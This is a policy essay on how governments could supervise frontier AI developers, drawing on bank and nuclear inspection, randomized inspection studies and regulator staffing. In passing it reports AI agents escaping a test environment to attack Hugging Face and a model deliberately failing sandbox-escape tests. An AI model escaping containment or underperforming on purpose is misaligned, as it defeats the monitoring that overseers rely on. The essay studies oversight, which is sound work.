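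In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention the pledge. His conclusion seems right, because an employee whose employer approved each conversation in advance would not have ordinary employee access. The programme could still produce valuable research, and OpenAI describes it as a first phase.

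### Secrets, security and cost

Evaluators on site may learn trade secrets unrelated to their work, such as a new training method they overhear at lunch. Inspectors in other industries face the same problem. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to the bank's systems. International nuclear inspectors go to agreed points within a facility, and the state can send someone to accompany them.

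These precautions can also make inspections less useful. An escort protects secrets, but employees may not speak frankly in front of one. AI evaluators cannot always agree in advance on where to look, because an unmonitored agent could be running almost anywhere on the company's network. Logging what evaluators open would often be a better safeguard than preventing them from opening it, provided someone independent of the developer controls the log.

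Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor of the company they evaluated. They cite a US rule that bars some senior bank examiners, for one year, from working for a bank they supervised. That rule mainly prevents conflicts of interest. It does not stop an examiner from joining the bank's rivals, so an AI company worried about its secrets would need a different restriction. If that restriction were strong enough, evaluators might pose less risk than the company's own researchers, who may be free to leave for a competitor.

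Security concerns partly favor letting evaluators work on site. Remote testing exposes passwords and sensitive connections to the internet, while an evaluator at the developer's premises can use a company laptop in a controlled room. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but a similar attack could do more harm to an evaluator that kept developers' secrets on its own network.

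The legal risk of hosting evaluators is harder to remove. A court could demand an evaluator's findings, as a US court did when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A contract can require evaluators to warn the developer and ask the court for confidential treatment, but it cannot guarantee that the findings stay private. A voluntary system therefore puts companies that allow scrutiny at more legal risk than companies that refuse it. If the law required every large developer to host evaluators, refusing would no longer offer this advantage.

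Assessments also take up engineers' time, and few organizations have the skills to do them. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would reduce the work. The computing costs from the OpenAI review are large for a nonprofit but trivial for a frontier developer, so it makes sense for the company to cover them, as long as it cannot withdraw support because of unfavorable findings.

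### What an invitation cannot provide

Evaluators with only an invitation have no right of entry. The METR and Redwood team needed OpenAI's permission to return after the first two days, and without it they would have had to publish a much weaker report or none. Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors do not depend in this way on the goodwill of the firms they inspect.

Nobody at the company has a duty to answer them either. Wijk and colleagues found the OpenAI researchers forthcoming, but an employee who had made an embarrassing mistake could have declined to talk. A regulator with the power to compel testimony could require an answer and punish a false one.

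Evaluators also cannot order a repair. Anthropic quickly fixed the weakness that Rein found, but METR's public account describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal. Publishing a weakness might pressure a company to fix it, but could also help an attacker. An official with authority to order the repair could keep the details private.

If access is compulsory, engineers may speak less freely to an inspector whose notes could lead to a fine, and company lawyers may try to limit every conversation to what the statute requires. A law might preserve some candour by leaving routine assessments to independent evaluators and requiring them to send only serious or unresolved findings to the regulator. The regulator would still need its own right to enter companies that do not invite outside evaluators.

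## Continuous supervision and the measured effects of inspection

Banks and nuclear plants must give their regulators access. Officials collect internal information from them year-round, whether or not they suspect a violation, and have wide discretion over how to respond to what they find. This is called supervision, and some researchers want governments to apply it to frontier AI developers. It has a long record in other industries, with some convincing successes and some expensive failures.

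### Information joined with discretion

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision by two elements. Supervisors can obtain non-public information without a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing employees at all levels. They can also choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to requiring a change, delaying a launch or bringing an enforcement case.

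An official's access and discretion depend on each other. Suppose a developer's monitoring software does not cover a new kind of agent, and no rule mentions such agents. The official would need access to learn about the gap and discretion to do more than record it.

Under Wills's proposal, the law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. They would also see models that a company uses only internally, which current laws often miss.

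Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal outweighs the risk of giving officials so much discretion. Officials may use that discretion arbitrarily or too vigorously, and companies may not know what they have to do to comply.

Many US regulators already have staff who do this kind of work. Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, studied all nineteen large federal regulators and found that they had steadily gained authority to collect documents and enter private premises without suspecting wrongdoing. He calls the staff who use this authority regulatory monitors, and compares them to police officers on patrol and the agency's lawyers to prosecutors. But environmental inspectors, for example, can enter a plant as part of a neutral inspection plan, while police generally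 need a warrant or probable cause to enter a private space.

Monitors can also punish a firm without going to court. More frequent and intense inspections take up a firm's time and money, so the threat of them gives it a reason to cooperate. Some monitors can request changes to a company's internal processes even if it has not clearly broken the law. Van Loo gives the example of a complaint-review process that seems likely to miss future violations. A supervisor of AI companies with this power could request changes to a badly run alert queue before an important alert went unread.

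By this standard, the American AI laws provide for lawyers but not for monitors who would look around inside a developer that seems to be behaving well. The European Commission's requests for information come closer to monitoring, because the Commission can make them without suspecting a violation.

Monitors are also hard for outsiders to hold to account. The public cannot see most of their decisions, courts often cannot review them, and a president or agency director can cut back their work without changing the law.

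### One supervisory cycle at a large bank

Bank supervision is the most developed version of this system. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2015) describes how the largest US banks send supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly data on their business and controls. A typical supervisory cycle might begin when these data show that a bank relies increasingly on large deposits that customers could withdraw at any time, while its internal model predicts that they will stay.

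The supervisors raise this at one of their regular meetings with the bank's managers. They might ask how the managers became comfortable with the model's assumptions, a question that standard forms don't include. If the answer is weak, they schedule a deeper examination, in which they read the model's documentation, test its assumptions and interview the people who run it.

If supervisors find a fault, they can send the bank a private notice called a "matter requiring attention", which describes the problem and asks the bank to correct it, usually by a deadline. The notice carries no immediate penalty. Banks receive these notices routinely, and supervisors later check whether the bank fixed the problem.

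A bank that misses the deadline can face stronger measures. Supervisors can lower its rating, which they normally review once a year. According to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) by Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, a low rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and require it to seek approval for changes to its board or senior management. Officials can also hold up a merger, order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, impose fines or remove executives.

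These intermediate measures took a long time to develop. In the nineteenth century, the federal bank regulator's main sanction was to close a bank, which was too drastic for most problems. In 1966 Congress added the power to order a bank to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it added fines. An AI regulator that could only advise a developer or shut it down would have the same difficulty as the early bank examiners.

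Continuous supervision takes a lot of people. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in total. The top group still has eight banks, but the size of today's teams is unclear because, as Tarullo notes, the banking agencies do not report supervisory headcounts in a standard way. The Federal Reserve System had about 3,700 supervisory staff in 2022, up from 2,448 in 2001. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the Fed would reduce its supervision staff by 30%.

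### Inspectors based at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. The rules also prohibit staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors therefore have a legal right to much of what AI evaluators have had to negotiate with each developer.

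Because the inspectors are at the plant most days, they can attend the morning meeting, watch a repair in progress, notice when a pump sounds different from last week, and visit the control room at night. An inspector who came only twice a year would see the plant after it had prepared for the visit.

Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss a problem, and their agency may not act on what they find. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had developed over years while resident inspectors worked at the site. A few months before the discovery, the NRC had considered ordering an early shutdown to look for cracks in that part of the reactor, but agreed to let the plant run for several more weeks.

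Stationing an inspector on site is probably less useful at an AI company than at a reactor, because most of the evidence is in software and logs. Bank regulators, whose evidence is also mostly electronic, differ on whether to keep staff in the banks' offices. The main benefits of being on site at an AI company would be informal conversations and safer access to sensitive systems. A supervisor with good remote access and the right to visit unannounced might get most of the other benefits.

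### Does the argument carry over to AI?

The case for supervising AI developers depends on five features they are said to share with banks and nuclear plants: they are complex, they change quickly, they can game fixed rules, their failures could be very harmful, and there are few of them.

Of the arguments for continuous supervision, complexity is the easiest to accept. Officials need months to learn how one large company works, who makes the decisions and which records are reliable, so they learn more if they stay with that company. Frontier developers are large and complicated, and even their own researchers don't fully understand how the models work. But long familiarity with one company also increases the risk of capture.

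**Speed** is a weaker argument for supervision. A yearly audit could easily miss that a team switched off a monitor in March and restored it in May. A supervisor with regular access would have a better chance of catching this, but supervisors' meetings and examinations are too slow to stop an incident in progress. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests only after Hugging Face had stopped them, so a supervisor who relied on OpenAI for information would probably have known nothing until then either.

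The evidence on gaming comes from bank rules that were much more precise than anything in AI law. The first international capital rules required banks to hold capital against unused credit lines only if the lines lasted more than a year. According to Tarullo, banks responded by offering many credit lines that lasted just under a year. Supervisors inside the banks could see this happening, although the public could not. An AI supervisor might similarly notice engineers moving work to a type of agent that the monitoring rules did not cover. But companies can also adapt to supervisors by learning which questions they usually ask or by keeping awkward discussions off the record.

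Continuous supervision is expensive, so the stakes must be high to justify it. Bank failures have repeatedly damaged whole economies, whereas Wills accepts that many of the most serious AI risks are still speculative. He sees this as an argument for supervision, because officials could watch for danger now and wait for evidence before imposing restrictions. This is reasonable if supervision really is light at first. But officials with wide discretion and little evidence might intervene too much, and a company would find it hard to prove them wrong.

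The small number of firms makes the cost manageable. If the United States has five to ten frontier developers, a team of 20 for each would require 100 to 200 people, and employing them would cost very little compared with what the companies spend. The system would be much harder to run if dozens of companies could build equally dangerous models. Even 200 people with the right skills could be hard to find.

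### Supervising without a yardstick

The biggest difference between AI and the older industries is that there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI developer is. Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of damage to a reactor's core, and bank regulators set minimum levels of capital and of liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash).

The contrast with banking is limited because, as Tarullo points out, officials cannot observe a bank's risk of failure either. If a rule limited a bank to a 1% chance of failing, no regulator could check whether the bank complied. Regulators therefore use capital and liquidity as proxies for that risk. Tarullo thinks the main purpose of modern supervision is to find banks that meet the capital and liquidity requirements but are riskier than the rules were meant to allow.

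AI regulators do not have even an agreed substitute. Bank supervisors can work out roughly how much capital a bank is missing if it underestimates its mortgage losses. But nobody can say whether it is enough for a developer to monitor 97% of its internal agents, because that depends on what the other 3% can do.

This makes supervision both more necessary and harder to do well. It is more necessary because legislators cannot write good numerical rules without a measure, so someone has to use judgement. It is harder because AI supervisors would have to decide how much risk society should accept, whereas the bank supervisors Tarullo describes protect a balance between lending and safety that the rules already set. Bank supervisors effectively made that decision themselves in the 1960s, when there were few detailed rules. A developer could fairly object that it belongs to the legislature.

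An AI supervisor would benefit from comparing companies, as bank supervisors do in "horizontal" examinations, where they ask several banks the same question. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides on recent research, credits these examinations with identifying outliers early. An AI supervisor could ask every developer how long its alerts wait before someone reads them. If four companies took hours and the fifth took eleven days, the supervisor would have good reason to question the fifth. The method would fail if all five were equally careless, and it would provide little evidence about whether the best of them was safe.

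### What happened when the supervisors left

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because regulators watch the riskiest firms most closely. A simple comparison of firms could therefore make supervision look harmful, much as comparing patients with healthy people could make hospitals look dangerous. The best studies use events that changed the amount of oversight for reasons unrelated to how risky the firms were.

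One such event took place in 1983, when a regional regulator of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly financed home mortgages, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 supervision staff resigned instead of moving. Only two field agents remained to oversee almost 500 thrifts across five states. Later in that decade's thrift crisis, supervisors normally handled no more than three thrifts each.

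The regulator had relocated to be near a major airport, and local banking conditions had little to do with the move. Federally chartered thrifts in the region followed the same rules as those elsewhere, so Kandrac and Schlusche could separate the effect of supervision from that of the rules.

The affected thrifts increased the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. More of them later failed, and the published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), found that their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent ones. Commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, showed no similar pattern, so the local economy is unlikely to explain the results.

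Supervision took years to recover. In 1984, trainees made up 43% of the Dallas district's examiners, compared with 22% nationally, according to conference slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. In 1986, Washington sent 250 staff from around the country for a short period of intensive examinations, as Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* recounts. Kandrac and Schlusche's 2017 version found that the additional risk-taking stopped after the outside staff arrived.

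The case offers some support for Wills's emphasis on discretion. The thrift regulator divided its work between examiners, who checked the books, and supervisors, who could judge a thrift's management and press for changes. Most of the sudden staff losses were among the supervisors. But the move also disrupted examinations, whose number did not recover until 1986, so the study cannot show how much each group contributed.

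For AI regulators, the study is good evidence that firms can behave differently when nobody is watching, even if the rules stay the same. But the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI companies, because Congress had just allowed thrifts to make riskier investments, and deposit insurance meant that taxpayers would bear many of their losses.

Other banking research mostly points the same way. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra supervisory attention, with banks of similar size in other districts that do not. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans and more stable results, without lower growth or profits. However, *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) notes that people still fiercely dispute whether supervision is effective,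 and its conference slides summarize evidence that earlier intervention makes failures cheaper but also reduces lending.

### Two experiments with inspectors

Randomized experiments give cleaner evidence, though from industries that are less like AI. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in high-hazard industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers detected no effect on employment, sales or firms' survival.

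This shows that inspection can improve safety at ordinary firms, including ones that nobody suspected, without obviously damaging them. But those inspectors had clear rules for hazards such as missing machine guards and unsafe ladders, and injuries were common enough to count. There are no such clear rules for preventing an AI catastrophe, and catastrophes are too rare to count. The closer equivalent to injuries would be frequent small failures, such as unmonitored agents or late responses to alerts. Regulators could test whether inspections reduce those, although they would still have to assume that fewer small failures make a disaster less likely.

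An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a less encouraging result. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to roughly double the inspection rate for half of a sample of 960 industrial plants. They assigned the extra inspections at random instead of letting the regulator choose where to go. These inspections improved compliance only slightly.

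The researchers thought the extra visits were badly targeted, because those visits found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose itself. When the regulator decided where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Using a statistical model based on the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

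This is the most direct evidence for letting inspectors decide where to look, though the threefold figure depends on the model's assumptions as well as the experiment. The regulator's discretion was useful because it already had some idea of which plants were dirty. A new AI regulator would start with much less information. It would also inspect every developer, because there are so few, and would choose which teams, models and computing clusters to examine inside each one. It might be best to pick some at random at first, then use what it learned to target later inspections.

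### The bank whose supervisors saw the problems

The most prominent recent failure of supervision was at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years. Its customers were mostly technology companies, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It also gave up its protection against rising rates and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

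The rules let the bank ignore losses on bonds it intended to keep, so it reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022. If the bonds had been counted at market prices, its equity would have been about minus $3 billion. Tarullo calls this a textbook case of a bank that complied with the rules without being as safe as they were meant to make it, which is a problem supervisors are supposed to catch.

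The Federal Reserve's supervisors caught some of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Fed's April 2023 review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2022, supervisors lowered its rating for governance and started to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, but they had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

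The supervisors also underestimated the danger. According to Tarullo, they concentrated almost entirely on the bank's process for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much liquidity it had. When the bank's models gave unfavourable results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its investments, and the supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. The bank announced a large loss on 8 March, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

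A supervisor of AI companies could easily make the first of these mistakes by checking a developer's policies and committees but not what they are meant to control, such as which agents are running unmonitored today. If a developer changes an evaluation after a model fails it, the supervisor should ask the same questions that the bank's revised models should have prompted.

### Why supervisors hesitate

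Tarullo warns against concluding too much from one collapse. The public rarely hears about a bank that supervisors saved, and decisions that were difficult at the time look foolish once people know the outcome. He believes supervision makes banks safer overall but will keep failing periodically, even under leaders who want it to be strict.

Politics is one reason, because hardly anyone wants supervisors to discourage lending when the economy is growing. In 2006, the banking agencies proposed guidance on the risks of commercial property loans, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them with large losses on such loans. AI supervisors would probably face similar complaints if they delayed a popular model to prevent a harm that had never happened.

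Career incentives inside the agency also discourage supervisors from pursuing some problems. Senior officials cannot follow everything their staff do, so they set priorities, which gradually become a checklist. Supervisors who work through the list can show that they did their job. Those who pursue an unlisted problem have less time for the list and risk a rebuff from their superiors, which could also weaken their authority with the bank. When Tarullo asked supervisors about this, they generally told him that a bank's failure was a remote possibility, while departing from the agency's priorities would hurt their careers immediately.

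Relying on a checklist is an especially serious problem for AI because the next danger may be one nobody has listed. An agency could reserve part of each team's time for questions the team chooses itself, and ensure that staff are not penalized when an inquiry finds nothing.

Leaders can also deliberately weaken supervision without changing any rules. Since 2025, US banking agencies have told supervisors to focus on "material financial risks" and less on processes. The Fed now lets a large bank count as "well managed" despite deficient governance if its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. It has also restricted horizontal examinations. Supporters say the changes make supervision more consistent and less burdensome, and Tarullo agrees that supervisors sometimes pay too much attention to minor procedures. But he thinks the overall policy is badly misguided, and outsiders may not find out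 whether he is right until the next crisis.

Slow escalation may be the easiest weakness to reduce. After the 2023 failures, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for faster escalation of supervisors' concerns. Tarullo suggests a process that names who must decide and sets a deadline, though he expects it to help only slightly.

Congress tried a more automatic approach after the thrift crisis, when it required regulators to take certain steps as a bank's capital fell. That would not have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital stayed well above the minimum. For AI, the trigger could be a missed repair deadline. If a developer had not restored a disabled monitor by the agreed date, the case would automatically go to a senior official, who would have two weeks to order the repair or record a reason for waiting. Officials could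 apply this rule without an agreed measure of AI safety, because they would only need to know the deadline and whether the monitor was running.

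## Staff, technical skill and independence from industry

Even a simple check, such as whether a disabled monitor is running again, needs an official who can read the system's logs. For harder checks, a regulator needs staff who can tell a good safety test from a bad one, as well as computers and a secure place to rerun tests. People with these skills are scarce, and many of them work for AI companies or used to.

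### What the job takes

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed to escape from a sandbox in ten attempts. An official without technical training could do little more than record the result. A specialist would ask how long each attempt lasted, which tools the model had, whether the test software worked, and whether the model failed on purpose, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did in Apollo Research's tests.

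Ten attempts are also too few. If a model escapes in 5% of attempts, the chance of seeing no escape in ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

Repeating a test with an agent that works for hours uses a lot of computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns that developers and policymakers may underestimate a model's abilities if they rely on cheap tests, and that the most informative tests may be expensive. A regulator with a small computing budget could therefore conclude that a model is harmless when a well-funded attacker could get it to do much more.

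Officials also need secure facilities. When Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, the talks turned to how the agency could use it securely, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. A test facility has to prevent the model from escaping or being stolen. OpenAI's agents got out of the company's test environment before they attacked Hugging Face, and a government laboratory could make the same mistakes.

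According to etailment, the European Commission is in close contact with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI about the secure test environments it is building, but it declined to give details. The Commission probably needs their help, because developers know best how to run their models. It should still withhold the test questions from the companies and decide on its own what counts as a pass.

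A regulator also benefits from staff who know each company's history. An official who has followed a developer for three years may notice that this year's report uses an easier test than last year's. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice, advertises jobs for operations specialists who would keep track of each provider and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines. But the Commission can extend their one-year contracts to at most six years, so the office will regularly lose the people who know the companies best.

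### How many people the public bodies have

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, but most of them do not work on the most advanced models. Before the enforcement powers began, Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press reports from around the end of July give slightly lower counts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37. The difference is small and may come from vacancies or from whom each source counted.

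It is harder to tell how fast the unit is growing. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people. Two months later, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Most of the new staff had probably not arrived yet or had gone to other units. The recruitment notice lists about 40 contract jobs expected during 2027, if the budget allows, split mainly between the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. Some of these may be among the 38 that AP reported, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

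The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. He may be good at getting things done inside the Commission, but he will depend heavily on his technical staff.

AISI is bigger, with over 100 technical staff, and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the British government department it belongs to. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST plans to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year (NIST's *Budget updates and discussion*). Jay Obernolte, a congressman who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million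 a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

Model access alone could use up the smaller budget. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of model access to study the Hugging Face attack, so 27 studies of that size would cost CAISI $10.8 million, excluding salaries.

Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. They test models by agreement with the developers and cannot fine anyone. They also work for governments that may not want their results made public. In June 2026, a US senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). If CAISI did stop, outside experts could no longer check its methods.

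California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates disaster response, and New York's DIGIT is part of a large financial regulator, so the total headcount of either parent agency is a poor guide to how many people there can read an AI evaluation. DIGIT does have colleagues who supervise banks, and they could teach it how to build up knowledge of a company.

### Pay and recruitment

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays well by government standards. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, its job advertisement from this summer. At the top level, a technical allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary.

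The top offer is worth roughly $195,000. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. No civil service is likely to match that, so public bodies have to attract people in other ways. AISI offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and direct influence on government, and can consider applicants of any nationality.

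The AI Office has less room to compete for staff. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes the office's slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales. The 2027 contract jobs are also open only to EU citizens, which rules out many people who have worked at the leading American companies. EU institutions can employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but doing so can provoke political opposition. The American economist Fiona Scott Morton withdrew from a senior Commission post after critics including President Macron objected to the choice of a non-EU candidate (Euronews, 2025).

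Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025. AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

A reputation for skill can help a public body get access. When Anthropic had not yet given EU bodies access to Mythos, the Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggested that the company might want only the best outside testers. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and contrasted it with AISI, which has a proven record (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). The AI Office can now compel access, but its staff still need technical skill to notice a misleading answer.

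### A rough staffing calculation

Bank supervision offers one way to judge whether the safety unit is big enough. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the largest US banks. Teams of that size for five frontier developers would require

5 × 15 = 75 to 5 × 20 = 100 people.

This is two to three times the 36 people (about seven per developer) that Stan reported. If all 38 new staff joined the unit, it would have 74 people, almost exactly the lower figure.

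The calculation leaves out a lot of work. The AI Office sent some of its first information requests to more than 30 companies, Mondaq reports, and its staff have to read the replies. The number of advanced developers could also grow. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected this if companies found ways to improve models without ever-larger training runs, and asked how the AI Office would then divide its "scarce resources". The unit's staff also have duties besides supervision, such as developing test methods.

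The bank comparison could also make the estimate of staff needed too low or too high. Other agencies supervise the same banks, so the Fed's teams were only part of the effort. But a frontier developer employs far fewer people than a large bank, so a smaller team might be enough.

Unlike bank supervisors, an AI regulator would also need staff to run laboratory tests. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimated that gathering evidence on a single threat from an AI model could take up to a dozen auditors. The Commission has singled out four threats: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. A team of 12 for each threat, testing each developer's models in turn, would add 48 people and bring the total to between 123 and 148.

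Others have proposed similar staffing levels. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet thinks the work probably needs more than 150 staff. Eight think tanks asked the Commission for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units together.

| Staffing level | People | Source |
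|---|---|---|
| Safety unit, July 2026 | 36 | Stan |
| Safety unit plus all 38 new staff | 74 | Stan and AP |
| Bank-style teams for five developers | 75–100 | Calculation above |
| The same teams plus testers for four threats | 123–148 | Calculation above, using Stein and colleagues |
| Touzet's estimate | More than 150 | Dagens PS |
| Think tanks' request for 2030 | 160 | AI Founders |
| Voss's minimum for two units | 200 | Transformer |

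The rough agreement isn't strong evidence, because nobody has run an AI regulator for long enough to know what the work requires. But the Commission has built a team of this size before. It aimed to have 202 full-time staff by the end of 2025 to enforce its law on online platforms (Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*).

Stein and colleagues expect a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US to need hundreds of audit staff if governments do much of the testing themselves. They scaled the number of public staff in each of nine oversight systems, including aviation, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity, to the size of the US generative AI industry, then about $25 billion. They call the result a rough first estimate and admit that an industry's revenue may not determine how many audits it needs. The estimate is useful mainly for its order of magnitude, which is well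 above 36.

The mix of staff a regulator needs depends on whether it does its own assessments. The US Food and Drug Administration assesses complicated products itself, so more than 70% of the people on its audit teams are technical specialists. An agency that mostly oversees private auditors can employ more generalists.

### Which work should stay in public hands

A government could need fewer officials if it left some checks to private auditors. Stein and colleagues propose three steps for deciding which checks to leave to them.

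The first step in choosing an auditor is to ask how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Under this approach, a company could choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardized. The second step is to ask who has the skills and access, or could build them efficiently, given the number of audits. The third is to pick the type of auditor that fits.

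By these criteria, public bodies should be directly involved in testing models for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when the tests require sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that require only a model's answers. Public officials would accredit these auditors and check the quality of their work.

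The approach is sensible, but it is hard to classify the monitoring of internal agents under it. Stein and colleagues would mostly leave ordinary checks on governance and security to the market, with an exception for some sensitive security audits. Although an audit of monitoring looks like an ordinary check, it should probably fall under the exception, because the auditor would learn exactly which agents nobody is watching, and that information would be very valuable to an attacker.

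In the nine cases, public bodies did more of the auditing in critical industries with few large firms. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether that made the audits more effective, so the cases cannot show which way of dividing the work is best.

### Two kinds of capture

Officials who understand AI companies well have often worked for one. The AI Security Institute says that its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This experience helps them ask good questions, but it also creates a risk of regulatory capture, which can be material or cultural.

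Material capture works through self-interest. An official might go easy on a company because they own its shares or hope to work there. An agency can have a material interest too. AISI could lose access to unreleased models if it upset the developers who provide them, whereas the AI Office has a legal right to that access.

Cultural capture can affect officials who have nothing to gain from favoring the industry. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators may adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire their status or belong to the same social networks. An official whose old team always had a backlog of alerts might see an unread alert as normal and not think to record it.

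Hiring from industry makes both kinds more likely. Recruits may still hold shares, have friends at the company and expect to go back. The AI Office's contracts add to the problem, because nearly everyone on them has to find another job within six years, and developers are the obvious employers. But some people leave AI companies because they think the companies are careless, and they may be the toughest officials.

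An official can also absorb a company's views without having worked there. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks.

### Do the remedies work?

**Rotation** moves officials to a different company before they become too comfortable with the one they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. The best evidence on changing supervisors comes from smaller American banks, where federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors.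 Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient.

This shows that who does the examining matters a lot, even under identical rules. But the supervisors came from different agencies with different priorities, so swapping two colleagues at one agency might not have the same effect. The study also found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the leniency. A small AI regulator would lose some of its accumulated knowledge with each rotation, though moving one team member at a time would limit the loss.

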